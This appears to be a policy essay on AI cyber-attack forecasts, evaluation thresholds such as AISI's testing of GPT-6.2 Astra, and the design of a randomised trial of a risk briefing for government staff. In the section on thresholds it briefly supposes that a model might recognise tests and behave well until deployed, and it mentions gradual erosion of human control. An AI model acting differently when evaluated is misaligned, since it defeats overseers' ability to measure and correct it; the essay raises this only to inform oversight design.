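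Recent British warnings show why forecasts need expiry dates. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, said of AI's effect on cyber operations, "The timeline is not years, it is months." By late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November the head of the NCSC said there might be an unprecedented rise in attacks in the "coming months".

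Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using known weaknesses and tools that gave them no new abilities. A sceptic could have called the June warning a false alarm in September, and a supporter could call it correct now, because "months" has no end date and the alliance hadn't said what it would count.

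NCSC's *Cyber chief* gives a clearer deadline, warning of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The warning would be easier to check if it defined such an attack and gave a probability. For example, the NCSC could say there is a 70% chance (an invented figure) that an AI agent will disrupt an essential British service for at least a day by the end of November 2028.

A public record should list every forecast with its date, any revisions, the reasons for them and the outcome. If about seven in ten of an agency's 70% forecasts come true, those forecasts are well calibrated. Officials can check this only if the record includes the forecasts that did not come true.

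### Crossing a threshold unnoticed

The main objection to fixed thresholds is that AI may cross them before anyone measures it. According to Constantin, AISI had an early copy of GPT-6.2 Astra and finished four days of testing on 13 November. It published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by then. AISI could tell that the ability was new only because it had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

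One remedy is to set the trigger below the level that would be dangerous. How far below depends on the delay between a model gaining an ability and officials hearing about it:

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose AISI tests models every six months and takes a month to report, so the longest delay is seven months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the trigger should be half the dangerous length. If progress is twice as fast, the trigger should be a quarter of the dangerous length.

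Another remedy is to act when nobody can show that a model is below the threshold, which gives developers a reason to produce better evidence. OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability on a scale that includes "High" and "Critical". A model counts as Critical if, for instance, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-secured targets when given only a general goal. In August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. But "we can't rule it out" easily turns into "it can" as officials pass it on, so a warning issued on this basis should be clearly labelled as one about a capability that hasn't been ruled out.

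Both remedies produce more false alarms, which is tolerable if responding at the lower levels takes few resources. Neither helps much with dangers for which no good test exists. Nobody can run a trial of the gradual erosion of human control, and a model that recognises tests might behave well until it is in use. For those dangers, a fixed review date is more dependable than a threshold.

### Testing the page on staff

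Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such material in a randomised trial and keeping its creators out of the feedback rounds. For the hospital page, a trial could compare two versions with identical facts, one stating the conditions beside the result and the other putting them in a limitations paragraph at the end. The trial should exclude the alarmist version, because some of the staff might repeat it in a real meeting.

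1. Five or six aides think aloud as they read a draft, and the writers fix what they misunderstand.
2. An outside team writes the questions and the marking scheme, and publishes both before the trial.
3. A computer randomly assigns each office to one version, and one staffer from each office reads it.
4. With the page out of sight, the staffers explain in their own words how AI could help someone attack a hospital, how likely that is and what nobody knows yet.
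5. Two people who don't know who read which version mark the answers.
6. Four weeks later the staffers answer the same questions without rereading the page.

The right answer to the question about likelihood is that the test doesn't show how often an attack would succeed, so a staffer who confidently gives a percentage has misread the page. The main measure could be the share of staffers who still remember after four weeks that nobody was defending the network. The researchers should also ask which option each staffer prefers, but not count any answer as a success. A version that changes preferences without improving understanding is persuading staffers rather than informing them.

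Comparing the new page with AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) would be less fair, because that paper's abstract mentions the disabled safeguards but not the missing defenders or the setup error. Any question about either omission would favour the new page.

Barrett and colleagues don't discuss sample size. A common rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

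people per version = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average share who answer correctly and d is the difference between the versions. To detect a rise from 50% to 70%, the trial needs 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.04 = 96 people per version. If a third of them drop out before the retest, it has to start with 144 per version, or 288 in all.

Recruiting officials is the harder problem. At the 2% response rate of the 2021 survey of US state legislators, researchers would have to invite 14,400 offices, nearly twice as many as that survey reached. A trial designed to detect only a very large difference, such as 40% against 80%, could start with 72 people, but recruiting them would still take 3,600 invitations.

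Researchers would do better to test briefings at events staff already have to attend, such as a civil service training course or an induction for new legislators' aides. Trainees may know less than a minister's adviser, so the results might not fully apply to advisers. Researchers could also have each person read two pages on different subjects, one in each layout, which would reduce the number of people needed. A trial with only a dozen staff can't show which version is better, but it can still reveal a sentence that most of them misunderstand.
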